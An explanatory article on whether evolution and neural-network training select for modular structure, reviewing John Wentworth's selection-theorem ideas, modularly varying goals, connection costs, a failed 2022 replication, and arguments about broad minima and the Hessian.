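# Does training select for modular neural networks? The selection-theorem arguments of John Wentworth and Lucius Bushnaq's team

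## What Wentworth claimed about selection and modular structure

A system is modular to the degree that it divides into parts that interact much more within themselves than with one another. Animals, for example, have a heart, lungs and a gut that each do a distinct job. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Between 2019 and 2022 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that any process that searches hard for good designs, whether natural selection or the training of a neural network, should produce modular systems under some conditions. He also thought it should be possible to prove what those conditions are. In 2022 a team he mentored (Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague who posts as Avery) began to test and revise the idea. They published mainly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected websites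 where alignment researchers post work in progress.

Interest in modularity comes largely from the fact that engineers can look at every number inside a trained network and still not know what the network is doing. Separable parts would at least give them somewhere to start.

### Networks, optimisers and modules

A neural network is a function that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results and passes on a transformed sum. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does its task, for instance the average penalty for mislabelling a photograph. Training is a search for parameters that make the loss low.

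Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all modern AI, does this search with calculus. At each step it computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The new parameters are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the current parameters, ∇L is the slope of the loss and η is the step size. A genetic algorithm searches without computing slopes. It keeps a population of candidate designs, mutates and recombines them at random, lets the best scorers reproduce, and repeats this over many generations. The difference matters because most of the experiments behind Wentworth's argument used genetic algorithms, while the systems he hoped to understand are trained by gradient descent.

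Biologists had a working definition of a module before any of this. For Wagner, Pavlicev and Cheverud, in *The road to modularity*, a network of interactions is modular if it consists of relatively autonomous components with dense connections inside them. The usual way to put a number on this is the Q score, which compares the connections inside proposed modules with the number expected by chance:

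$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{v,w}\left[A_{vw} - \frac{k_v k_w}{2m}\right]\delta(c_v,c_w)$$

*m* is the number of connections (edges) in the network, *A*<sub>vw</sub> is 1 if an edge joins nodes *v* and *w* and 0 otherwise, and *k*<sub>v</sub> is the number of edges that meet at *v*. The term *k*<sub>v</sub>*k*<sub>w</sub>/2*m* is roughly the number of edges expected between the two nodes if edges were placed at random, given how many each node has. The last factor is 1 when both nodes belong to the same module and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a module count.

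For example, two triangles joined by a single edge have seven edges in total, three inside each triangle and one between them. If each triangle is a module, each contains 3/7 of the edges. The edge counts of its three nodes are 2, 2 and 3, which sum to 7 of the network's 14, so we would expect it to contain (7/14)² = 1/4 of the edges by chance. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − 1/4, and Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 5/14, about 0.36. Moving one of the two bridging nodes into the other triangle's module lowers Q to 6/49, about 0.12, and putting all six nodes in one module lowers it to zero.

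Researchers search for the split with the highest Q. They then usually adjust the result against the average for randomly wired networks, since even a random network has some split that looks slightly modular. To apply this measure to a neural network, researchers first have to convert it into a graph of this kind. There is more than one way to do that, which later caused problems for the team.

### Organisms and evolved circuits

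In November 2019 Wentworth posted *Evolution of Modularity*, a short piece based on a chapter of the biologist Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. It starts from the observation that organisms are modular at many scales. For example, protein subunits keep their function when biologists fuse them to other proteins, swapping a receptor circuit makes a bacterium follow a different chemical, and manipulating certain genes turns a fly's antennae into legs. National Geographic describes maps of interacting genes as dense clusters of links with a few links between clusters, and also reports modularity in plants, fungi, protozoans and bacteria.

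Designs from genetic algorithms look nothing like this. Wentworth called them a mess and wrote that the statistics support that description. Genetic algorithms simulate evolution, with both mutation and selection, so something else must account for the difference.

Wentworth's answer was that the requirements on organisms in nature keep changing, but not all at once. If a population of animals moves somewhere with different food, the requirements on digestion change but those on breathing don't. An animal with a separate gut and lungs can adapt by altering the gut. In a design without such separate parts, a mutation that improved digestion would be likely to disrupt breathing too. A typical genetic algorithm pursues one fixed goal, so it doesn't favor designs whose parts can be changed separately. His evidence came from simulations by Nadav Kashtan and Alon, in which circuits evolved by a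 genetic algorithm became modular when the goals kept changing but continued to share sub-tasks. He summarized the idea as "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment."

The post's biological examples come from Alon's book. Different bacteria need to pursue or avoid different chemicals, with different trade-offs between speed and energy, and their navigation machinery has separate components for sensing, processing and motion. By contrast, the demands on the ribosome, the cell's machine for building proteins, hardly ever vary, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

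The ribosome is the most useful of these cases because it shows that the theory does not predict modules everywhere. Still, people who already had the theory in mind picked these examples. Nobody in the post measures how much the demands on a set of biological systems vary and then checks whether modularity rises with the variation. Wentworth acknowledged that he had seen qualitative but not quantitative evidence that changing goals are a realistic model of biological evolution.

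### The extension to trained networks

Wentworth made much broader claims when he reviewed his own post during LessWrong's vote on the best writing of 2019. He tied the post to the general ideas that the universe has a simplifying, modular structure and that goal-oriented systems tend to evolve an internal structure that reflects it. Such systems would therefore come to resemble one another internally. He counted organisms, machine learning algorithms and the learning done by human brains among them, and concluded that trained deep networks probably have modular parts that humans can interpret, at least if they know the training environment. As support, he mentioned that researchers had already found considerable modularity in trained networks. He also wrote that the view still needed a more formal model with testable predictions.

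This prediction extends well beyond bacteria and depends on several conditions. The world has to divide into parts that can vary more or less independently, and training has to expose the network to that variation or to something with the same effect. The optimiser has to favour modular solutions over non-modular ones that score just as well. The modules also have to correspond to concepts people already have, since a network could divide neatly into parts that match no human concept.

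Wentworth supported the claims about the world and about shared concepts with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out in April 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, most physical systems have short summaries that are enough to predict their effects on things far away, these summaries are the concepts humans use, and a wide variety of minds and learning systems will arrive at approximately the same ones. A box of gas, for example, can be summarized by its energy, volume and number of molecules, because chaotic collisions soon wipe out nearly all information about where each molecule started. Similarly, a gear contains a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on its angle of rotation. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and wrote that the tools to test it did not yet exist.

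Readers disputed the claim of convergence. One commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that cultures and academic fields develop different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical, and that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track an imagined reference island against the stars and have great difficulty with Western bird's-eye maps. Replying to a related worry, Wentworth agreed that minds need not use all the same abstractions. A prehistoric tribe near the equator, for example, has no use for the concept of snow. He claimed that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive notion of snow will not have slightly different notions of it.

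That helps explain how people understand each other's words, but it gives less support to the prediction about networks. A network could learn a natural abstraction that no human has thought of yet, and the module that handled it would be distinct but not readable.

In a May 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth distinguished abstraction from modularity. He said abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world, while modularity, in this context, is about the internal structure of systems under selection pressure. If the two were the same thing, the claim that one comes to reflect the other would be trivial.

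### The selection-theorem programme

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, September 2021) gave that name to general results about what kind of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or economic competition will favour in some broad class of environments. By "kind of agent" Wentworth meant what the agent's main components are (a goal, say, or a model of the world), what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical or computational material the agent is made of. A theorem typically assumes some of this and derives the rest. A result about the best designs, or about most good designs, would count even if it didn't describe the selection process, provided there is reason to think selection reaches those designs.

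His standard example was a family of results called coherence theorems. They apply to an agent that deals with its environment only by accepting or refusing bets, and whose strategy is not dominated, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. Someone who would pay a small fee to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to get the apple back has a dominated strategy, because they would lose money and end up where they began. The theorems show that an agent whose strategy is not dominated behaves exactly as if it had a probability for each outcome and a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), and chose whatever maximised expected utility. Wentworth explained in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* that a selection process that can find the dominating strategies should replace the dominated ones, so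 we should expect to see agents that behave this way if the assumptions fit.

Coherence theorems tend to assume something like money and an agent with no internal state that affects its preferences, and these assumptions often don't hold. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described a stock market that starts with 100 shares each of Apple and Google and ends up with 150 of each. Depending on the trades that got it there, the market might then exchange the shares one for one or two for one, because trading shifts wealth between people with different tastes. No single utility function describes such a market, even though an outsider can't extract free money from it.

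Coherence theorems are also limited because they concern only behaviour, and an agent can act as if it had a utility function without any component inside it that stores one. A researcher who wants to find the goal inside a trained network needs a result about internal structure, and Wentworth thought studying modularity was the way to get one. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (October 2021), he wrote that the problem he found most interesting was whether evolved agents have separate modules for world models, goals and search. He believed they did, for large-scale evolved agents in sufficiently complex environments. He expected a theorem on when selection produces modules of any sort to "open the door" to theorems about these particular ones. He saw two routes to it: the argument from changing goals, and a newer argument that modular designs keep working when their parameters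 shift a little, which makes them easier for an optimiser to find.

Wentworth offered a research direction. He had not proved a theorem on modularity, and wrote that as far as he knew no general one existed. Earlier that year he had said he was not even sure what the theorems linking learning systems to the abstractions they learn should be.

Others have since proved selection theorems about agents, though not the one Wentworth wanted. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that agents able to pursue a flexible range of goals must have learned a predictive model of their environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, cites Wentworth and derives a result called "informational modularity". It concerns an agent that bets on future observations, with the bets sorted into separate blocks. If the agent's success rate is close on average to the best possible, then within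 every block its memory can only rarely treat two histories as the same when they call for opposite, confident bets. This constrains what the memory must keep but does not require it to keep the blocks in separate places, so an agent that stored its whole history with the blocks mixed together would still meet the condition. The proof also does not involve gradient descent or any other training method.

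### The 2022 team

The first sustained attempt to act on Wentworth's proposal began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out alignment research. McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery worked on it with Wentworth as their mentor. According to McDougall's sequence page *Selection Theorems: Modularity* (2022), they continued after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The three were new to alignment research, and published their first posts in April 2022 after about ten weeks of part-time work.

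Bushnaq's team began with Wentworth's puzzle about genetic algorithms and soon widened it. Modern networks trained by gradient descent apparently show some modularity even though nobody deliberately changes their goals, so an explanation that covered only evolution would leave out the systems people build. The team's stated aim was to find a theorem, or a small set of them, specifying when modularity arises in any kind of system.

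Their interest in the subject had a lot to do with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. People explain how to recognise a cat by describing its whiskers and the shape of its face. If a network has parts that correspond to such things, researchers can study them one at a time. The team treated it as an open question whether networks have such parts. In June 2022, Wentworth gave as another reason that interpretability researchers have to redo much of their work whenever a new type of network appears. With a good selection theorem, they could trace a structure found in one network back to the feature of the environment that produced it, then work out where to look for its counterpart in a network of a different design.

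The team also hoped to locate goals inside artificial agents. People seem able to keep what they want somewhat separate from what they believe, and the team asked whether agents' goals might likewise form modules, and whether training could encourage this. In the use they sketched, developers would train a weak agent whose behaviour they could still check, find the module that holds its goals, and freeze those parameters. They would then let the rest of the system become more capable, with training set up so that the agent kept using the frozen goals instead of developing new ones. The team highly doubted that this could work, and offered the sketch to show why they cared about the foundations.

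## Do changing goals produce modules?

Wentworth proposed that organisms are modular because some requirements in nature change while others stay the same. Biologists call this idea modularly varying goals (MVG). Bushnaq's team found no definition of a modular change in the papers that proposed MVG, so they wrote one before trying to explain why such changes should produce modules.

### The argument from faster adaptation

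Suppose training alternates between two loss functions, L₁ and L₂. The team called this change modular if a network that does well on L₁ and a network that does well on L₂ can differ only in the parameters of a single module. For simplicity, they took "does well" to mean reaching the lowest possible loss, and assumed that the networks have far more parameters than they need.

Their main example was the retina task, in which a network receives eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Under the first goal, it must detect whether target patterns appear on both sides ("L and R"), and under the second, whether one appears on at least one side ("L or R"). A modular solution could have one detector for each side, which outputs 1 if its pattern is present and 0 if not, and a final unit that adds the two outputs. If the final unit fires when the sum exceeds 1.5, the network computes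 "L and R", and changing only that threshold to 0.5 makes it compute "L or R".

When the goal switches, a tangled network may need changes almost everywhere, but a modular one has to retune only one part. If that part holds a tenth of the parameters, the optimiser has a tenth as many dimensions to search. With 20 on/off parameters, for example, this cuts the number of possible settings from about a million to four. Selection under changing goals should therefore favour modular networks, because they recover sooner after each change.

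Real optimisers don't try every setting, so they would gain much less than this. Close to a minimum, the number of steps gradient descent needs depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives describing how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Descent is slower when the ratio between the sharpest and shallowest curvature is larger. The team guessed that this ratio grows at a rate between √D and D, where D is the number of parameters. If so, a network with a tenth of the parameters would train three to ten times as fast in this region. They were unsure of the estimate and asked readers for advice, but expected the number of parameters to matter more when the optimiser is still far from a minimum.

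A commenter pointed out that the definition is too broad. A network can often do its task with, say, 10% of its parameters. A change between almost any two goals then counts as modular, because the second network can replace that 10% entirely and leave the unused 90% alone. Bushnaq called this "a very good point". To rule out such cases, the definition would have to require that the unchanged parameters contribute to both networks' performance.

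The team also noticed a more serious problem. Their definition guarantees that a modular solution exists, but not that an optimiser will choose it. A non-modular network might handle the switch between these two goals even better, and an optimiser that repeatedly makes that switch could select it. In the retina example, the modular network changes only one number to switch goals. A non-modular network can't change fewer, but it can tie if changing one of its thresholds happens to turn "and" into "or".

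Non-modular designs may replace modular ones even when the two score equally, because there are so many of them. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually score better too. Even when researchers start simulated evolution from a modular design, the modules soon disappear, because so many possible mutations connect one module to another that at least one nearly always improves the score.

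### Kashtan and Alon's experiments

The main evidence for MVG comes from two genetic-algorithm experiments that Kashtan and Alon published in 2005. One evolved logic circuits. *Facilitated Variation*, a later study of such circuits, describes the method. Each circuit consists of NAND gates, which output false only when both inputs are true, and a string of bits encodes the wiring. A circuit's fitness is the fraction of possible inputs for which it gives the right output.

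One goal in that study combines two XOR operations (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) with an OR. Although this goal divides neatly into parts, circuits that evolved under a fixed goal of this kind did not. *Evolution of Modularity* reports that when Kashtan and Alon replaced one or two pieces of the goal every 20 generations and kept the rest, the circuits became modular. They also reached a given level of performance much sooner than circuits with a fixed goal.

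Kashtan and Alon's other experiment evolved small neural networks on the retina task. Networks evolved only on the goal "L and R" were not modular. When the goal alternated between "L and R" and "L or R", the networks developed a module for each side and a small final part that combined the two signals. Only this final part had to change when the goal changed.

### The failed replication

In 2022 Bushnaq's team tried to reproduce the retina result, also with a genetic algorithm. They left out the logic circuits because the neural networks were easier to implement and more relevant to machine learning. They also used a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon for choosing which networks reproduce. Their networks were non-modular with both fixed and alternating goals, and stayed that way when the team varied the mutation rate and population size and tried several other selection rules.

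The team argued that if MVG is as general as the 2005 paper suggests, small differences in the set-up shouldn't matter. They had two possible explanations but could not yet tell which was right. Repeated switching might have selected tangled networks tuned to that one switch, or their algorithm might have been unable to find the modular solutions.

Other simulations suggest that details of the set-up can matter a great deal. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random number to the strength of a connection with mutations that multiply it by a random number. When the goals were modular, only multiplication produced modules. A connection that has shrunk almost to zero stays near zero under multiplication, whereas addition soon pushes it away. Gradient descent also changes parameters by addition, but its steps follow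 the slope of the loss rather than being random, so this result may not carry over to it.

*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports a second negative result from simulated gene networks. The target pattern of gene activity alternated, but modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters. The researchers suspected that this was because the whole target changed each time. Modules still did not evolve when only half the genes took part in the changing contest between host and parasite, a setup closer to what MVG requires.

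Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that alternating goals did raise modularity when the goals changed fast enough. They used nearly the same mutation rules as Kashtan and Alon, but a general-purpose selection algorithm. This suggests that modularly varying goals can work in small evolved networks, and that the effect doesn't depend on one particular selection algorithm. The 2022 failure is therefore better evidence that the effect is fragile than that it doesn't exist.

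Logic circuits have also become modular when goals varied from place to place. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, four populations of 1,000 circuits exchanged migrants every generation. The circuits became modular when the goals differed in a modular way and local populations sometimes went extinct, but not when all four places had the same goal.

Bushnaq's team planned a more exact replication of the retina experiment. In June 2022 they also asked readers to repeat the logic-circuit experiment, and mentioned that Kashtan still had the original code and seemed happy to share it.

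### Connection costs

Clune and colleagues were mainly interested in a different explanation, that modules arise as a side effect when evolution favours networks with fewer or shorter connections. Evolution might favour such networks because connections take resources to build and maintain, and signals take time and energy to travel along them.

They tested this on two versions of the retina task, both with the unchanging goal "L and R". In one version, selection depended only on the fraction of correct answers. In the other, it also depended on a connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The cost affected only a random 25% of selection decisions, so performance mattered more. They did 50 runs of each version, and each run evolved 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

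| Result on the retina task (medians, except the percentage of runs) | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which left and right inputs fell into separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "L and R" to "L or R" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "L or R" to "L and R" | 222.5 | 12 |

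The networks subject to the extra cost also performed better, perhaps because they had fewer parameters to tune. To see why selecting for performance alone didn't produce modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect performance across the whole range, so selection for correct answers did not favor modular ones. Among these perfect networks, those with the lowest cost were highly modular.

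The more modular networks needed far fewer generations to learn a new combination of the same sub-tasks, which supports a central step in the MVG argument. But these networks also had fewer connections, and connections were still penalized after the switch. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of modules from the benefit of having fewer connections to adjust.

Connection costs also raised the Q score on a task with no natural parts, in which networks had to detect whether any four pixels were on. These networks were less modular than those evolved with the same cost on the retina task, but the result means that sparse wiring alone can raise the score. The separation of inputs from the two sides into different modules is therefore more informative than the score.

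Using fewer parts does not always lead to modules either. In the logic-circuit study with four populations, evolution under a single goal found an error-free circuit with 11 gates, the fewest that can do the task, and it was not modular. Each NAND gate has two inputs, so a circuit with fewer gates also has fewer wires. The smallest design presumably lets the sub-tasks share gates. Whether a penalty on connections favours modules thus depends on whether the solution with the fewest connections is modular.

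Wentworth thought connection costs were unlikely to be the main cause of modularity across biology. If they were a tight constraint, he argued, organisms should spend a large share of their resources on connections. The human brain may do so, but a bacterium's signalling molecules take few resources to make. He also thought the mechanism was too delicate to explain something so widespread, because it works only if neither the costs nor the benefits of connections overwhelm the other.

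Clune and colleagues' results partly answer the second point, because they held with an unchanging goal even when the cost affected every selection decision. However, their algorithm preserves a range of trade-offs between performance and cost, and natural selection may preserve fewer.

Bushnaq regarded connection costs as a real cause of modularity but not the only one. A network with a limited number of connections has to keep the most necessary ones, and these will tend to reflect which features of the world are most closely linked. He still thought adaptation was important, because he found its connection to modularity intuitive and well supported. He also pointed out that designs are sometimes modular even on computers, where distance doesn't matter.

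Limits on connections can also encourage parts of a network to specialise when researchers divide the network from the start. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* describes a network with two sub-networks that each receive one handwritten digit. The correct output depends on whether both digits are odd or both even, so each sub-network needs to pass on only whether its own digit is odd or even. As the title indicates, the sub-networks specialised when the connections between them were extremely sparse. This doesn't explain how an undivided network would come to have two parts.

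Changing goals and connection costs are compatible explanations. In Clune and colleagues' simulations, the two together produced more modularity than either alone. Changing goals can't favour modular designs until some networks are modular enough to adapt faster, and connection costs could produce those first modules. Clune and colleagues also cite some biological evidence for changing goals, a finding that the modularity of bacterial metabolic networks correlates with how often their environments change. They add that it is unclear how many environments change in a modular way, or whether they do so often enough.

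### Does modularity grow with size?

Modern networks usually train on a single goal with no explicit penalty for connections, so neither explanation obviously applies to them. The team wondered whether stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step, in effect varies the goal. They also considered whether network size alone could make modules more common.

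One reader suggested that modular solutions might be easier to train. The number of possible parameter settings grows exponentially with a network's size, so training several small networks should take less computing power or data than training one large network. Bushnaq replied that the optimiser doesn't train the modules separately, because it uses only the total loss. If the answer depends on two modules, and one works perfectly while the other does badly, the loss is high and the optimiser may make the working module worse.

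This is also a problem for MVG under gradient descent. When the retina goal switches from "and" to "or", only the final unit needs to change. But the loss generally also has a nonzero gradient with respect to the two pattern detectors' parameters, so gradient descent starts to change them too. A small change would adapt the modular network to the new goal, but gradient descent won't necessarily make only that change.

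Another member of the team suggested that biology might avoid the problem by rewarding sub-tasks directly. The first eyes, for instance, may have done little more than detect bright light, which was already useful for navigating and hiding from predators.

Bushnaq still thought the reader's idea might be partly right. A hundred parameters form 4,950 pairs, while a million form about 500 billion. With enough parameters, fine-tuning all these interactions may become impossible, so the optimiser can find good solutions only by setting many of them to zero. That would explain why the tiny networks of 2005 were tangled while organisms and modern deep networks show modularity. But these systems differ in many ways besides size, and how modular deep networks look depends on the measure. Bushnaq thought the conjecture would be easy to test by training networks of increasing size, and the team included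 it in their June 2022 list of experiments for others to run.

### Randomly sampled goals

The failed replication led the team to propose randomly sampled MVG (RMVG). In Clune and colleagues' test of adaptation, the networks switched once to a goal they had never faced. The 2005 set-up instead kept returning to the same two goals, so a network could become tuned to that particular switch. RMVG draws goals from a set so large that they almost never repeat, while the sub-tasks stay the same. A network can then become tuned only to what the goals have in common. The team recognised that training might instead fail if the optimiser couldn't keep up with the changes.

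A reader tried this by training a neural network on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network saw two digits, x and y, side by side. In the control runs it always had to output x + y. In the other runs it had to output ax + by, where a and b were random non-zero integers from −8 to 8 that changed every 10 epochs (passes through the training data). The network never received a and b as inputs and could learn about them only through the loss. Training lasted 100 epochs, and a and b were both 1 for the last 10, so both groups finished on the same task. Each run drew only nine goals from 256 possibilities, so few would have appeared twice.

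To measure modularity, the reader kept one digit fixed, replaced the other at random and recorded how much the network's activations (the outputs of its units) changed. If v and w are the lists of activations before and after the replacement, the measure is

$$\frac{|v-w|}{\sqrt{|v||w|}}$$

where |v| is the length of v as a vector. In a network with a separate part for each digit, replacing one digit should leave many activations unchanged, so a lower score suggests more separation. The average was 0.68 ± 0.02 with the fixed goal and 0.55 ± 0.05 with changing goals, over about four runs of each. Once or twice, a network with changing goals failed to learn to predict anything.

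The score fell by about 19%, and the reader concluded that changing goals had some effect. But the score can fall without the network separating into specialised parts. For example, if the activation vectors have length 1, adding a unit that always outputs 0.73 would lower the score from 0.68 to 0.55, because it lengthens the vectors without changing the distance between them. The measure also doesn't identify which units respond to which digit, so it can't distinguish two specialised parts from a network in which every unit responds a little less.

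The two groups differed in other ways besides whether their goals varied. The control networks had 100 epochs to learn x + y, while the others had 10, and the targets for ax + by cover a much wider range than those for x + y. The team had proposed comparing changing values of a and b with fixed ones, which would have removed some of these differences.

The task itself may not require separate modules either. The network's second-to-last layer had two units. If one held x and the other y, the network could adapt to any new goal by changing the two weights that lead to the output. But it could do the same if one unit held x + y and the other x − y, since

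$$ax + by = \frac{a+b}{2}(x+y) + \frac{a-b}{2}(x-y).$$

Both units would then depend on both digits. Changing a and b creates pressure to keep information about each digit, but no pressure to keep it in separate units at that layer.

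## Do modular networks occupy broader minima?

Wentworth's second route to a theorem doesn't assume that goals change, so it could apply to a network trained by gradient descent on one fixed task. It starts from the idea that optimisers mostly find broad minima, where the loss stays low if the parameters change slightly. If modular networks occupy broader minima than other networks that do the task equally well, training should favour the modular ones.

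Wentworth argued in October 2021 that natural selection can't reach a design, however good, if every design near it is bad. He thought the same was true of gradient descent. One reason is that a broad minimum usually takes up more of parameter space, so a search from a random starting point is more likely to run into it. A minimum must also be stable for gradient descent to settle there. If the loss near a minimum is ½λx², each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance x by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. When the curvature λ exceeds 2/η, the steps overshoot by more and more. With a step size of 0.1, for example, gradient descent can't settle at a minimum whose curvature is above 20 in any direction. Stability therefore depends only on the sharpest direction, while the size of a minimum depends on its curvature in all of them.

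### Parameters behind an interface

Wentworth gave three arguments that modular systems have broad minima, and called them "hand-wavy". The first concerns the narrow interface between a module and the rest of the system. If a detector has 100 parameters but passes on only one number, many changes to its parameters should leave that number, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

For a single input, 99 of the 100 directions would be free. But the detector has to keep its output the same on every training input, and each input can add another condition. With 100 independent conditions, no free directions remain.

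Large non-modular networks have flat directions too. Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, considered a network with N parameters and one output, trained on k examples, where N is larger than k. Whatever its structure, there are usually at least N − k directions in which a tiny step leaves all its outputs on those examples unchanged. A non-modular network with 10,000 parameters and 1,000 examples therefore usually has at least 9,000 flat directions. A narrow interface alone doesn't give a modular network more flat directions than this. Keeping the outputs of two modules fixed on every example can take 2k conditions, twice as many as keeping only the final output fixed.

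A modular network can have more flat directions if its modules ignore part of the input. Hebbar argued that extra flat directions tend to appear when a network discards information that distinguishes its training inputs, because those inputs then impose overlapping conditions. In the retina task, eight pixels make 256 possible images, but the four pixels on each side make only 16 patterns. If one detector sees only the left side and another sees only the right, each has to keep its output fixed on 16 patterns. If both send yes-or-no signals, the final unit receives only four combinations. At most 16 + 16 + 4 = 36 conditions then fix the output on all 256 images, which guarantees N − 36 flat directions instead of N − 256. The advantage comes from each detector ignoring half the image, and a non-modular network might discard information in some other way.

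The influence of extra flat directions on training is also unclear. In networks with about 20 parameters and four data points, Hebbar found that the number of extra flat directions did not seem to predict which solution training would reach. On very small datasets, networks with more spare parameters were less likely to reach solutions with extra flat directions. Hebbar guessed that this was because larger networks have more of the less flat solutions. Hebbar later wrote that the post reporting these results had not held up well.

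If that guess is right, the number of minima matters as well as their size, so modular minima could each be broader and still take up less space in total. Simulated evolution also shows that a good modular solution can be hard to reach. In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, Tosh simulated the gradual evolution of a network's connections. Every simulation ended in a non-modular design, even though a high-performing modular one existed.

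### Damage to a single module

Wentworth's second argument, which he called more questionable, was that changing one parameter of a modular system will usually harm only one module. The rest will keep working, so performance won't fall far as long as the system can function without one of its modules.

In many systems, whether improving one module helps depends on how well the others work. If the left detector of a retina network always outputs 0, the network will always output no for "L and R", however well the right detector works. The argument also applies better to an optimiser that mutates a few parameters at a time than to gradient descent, which changes all of them at each step.

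One commenter on Wentworth's post thought that modular body plans might have evolved for nearly the opposite reason, which is that they let a small mutation have a large effect that isn't automatically bad, such as adding a whole body segment.

### The determinant argument

Wentworth thought a calculation could rescue this second argument. With two parameters, the Hessian at a minimum is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}a&c\\c&b\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det H=ab-c^2.$$

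The numbers *a* and *b* are the curvatures when each parameter changes alone, and *c* measures the interaction between the two parameters. A stronger interaction makes the determinant smaller. Wentworth took a large determinant to mean a broad minimum, and concluded that minima are broadest when parameters in different modules interact weakly.

Bushnaq objected that this seemed backwards. With only one parameter, the determinant is just the second derivative, and a larger second derivative means a sharper minimum. Near a minimum with zero loss, the parameters with loss below a threshold *T* form an ellipse of area

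$$\frac{2\pi T}{\sqrt{\det H}}.$$

If *a* and *b* are both 1, the area is proportional to 1/√(1 − c²). Raising *c* from 0 to 0.8 lowers the determinant from 1 to 0.36 and makes the area about 1.67 times larger. The interaction lets a change in one parameter partly cancel the effect of a change in the other, so the ellipse stretches in the direction where the changes cancel by more than it shrinks in the perpendicular direction.

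Wentworth replied that it was "embarrassingly plausible" that he had made a sign error and the argument was exactly wrong. He had pictured a broad minimum as roughly circular and a narrow one as long and thin. He also suspected he had held the wrong quantities fixed.

A commenter proposed using the inverse of the Hessian, since a large determinant of the inverse means a broad minimum. But inverting the matrix doesn't change the ellipse, so the proposal works only if the comparison holds the diagonal entries of the inverse fixed, instead of those of the Hessian. The inverse's diagonal entries determine how far each parameter can move if the other adjusts to compensate. If they are both 1 and the inverse's off-diagonal entry rises from 0 to 0.8, the area of the ellipse falls by 40%.

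| Held fixed in the comparison | Area with interaction, relative to none |
|---|---|
| How far each parameter can move alone (diagonal of the Hessian) | 1.67 |
| How far each can move if the other adjusts (diagonal of the inverse) | 0.60 |
| The length and width of the ellipse (eigenvalues of the Hessian) | 1.00 |

In the last row, the interaction only rotates the ellipse. The argument gives no reason to expect two networks that solve the same task to match on any of these quantities, so it doesn't show that modular networks have broader minima.

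It might work better as an argument about stability. In a comment on Hebbar's post, Bushnaq suggested that weaker interactions between modules might make a network's curvatures less extreme. This holds in the first row of the table, where the curvatures along the axes of the ellipse are 1 and 1 without the interaction and 1.8 and 0.2 with it. Gradient descent can therefore settle at a larger step size in the minimum without the interaction, even though that minimum has the smaller area.

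### Counting independent features

In 2022 Bushnaq's team published a more careful calculation of what makes a minimum broad. They assumed that the network fits its training data perfectly. If the loss is the sum of squared errors and the network has a single output *f*, each entry of the Hessian is then

$$H_{jk}=2\sum_x \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_k},$$

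where the sum runs over the training inputs. The Hessian therefore depends only on how the output responds to each parameter. The team called these responses features.

For example, if f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x, the features are 1, x and cos x. They are independent on most datasets, so any small change to the parameters raises the loss. If the last feature were 2x, raising θ₁ by 2 and lowering θ₂ by 1 would leave the output unchanged, and the minimum would be flat in that direction. Making a feature ten times larger multiplies the loss's curvature along its parameter by 100, so the parameter can move only a tenth as far for the same rise in loss. So a minimum is broader when the network has fewer and smaller independent features.

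The team hoped that independent features would form the basis of a good measure of modularity, but the post did not show that modular networks have fewer or smaller independent features. In the digit-pair task, for example, the last two units can hold x and y separately or mix them as (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The Hessian for the two final weights has the same eigenvalues in both versions, so the minima are equally broad with respect to those weights.

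A reader also pointed out that the calculation uses almost nothing specific to neural networks and would hold for nearly any smooth function. Bushnaq described it as a hint rather than a derivation.

In its June 2022 list of experiments, the team wrote that it had recently tested simple networks on the retina problem, and that the idea that modular solutions are broader seemed to hold up. The team asked others to replicate the result, but it gave no numbers, including how many networks it tested or how large the difference was. It also did not name the optimiser or the measure of modularity, so it is hard to give the result much weight.

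### What second derivatives miss

A network with more parameters than it needs usually has some directions of zero curvature. The determinant of its Hessian is then zero, so the formula for the size of the minimum gives infinity whether or not the network is modular. Researchers can avoid this by adding a constant to every eigenvalue, as a penalty on large parameters also does, but the result then depends partly on the constant.

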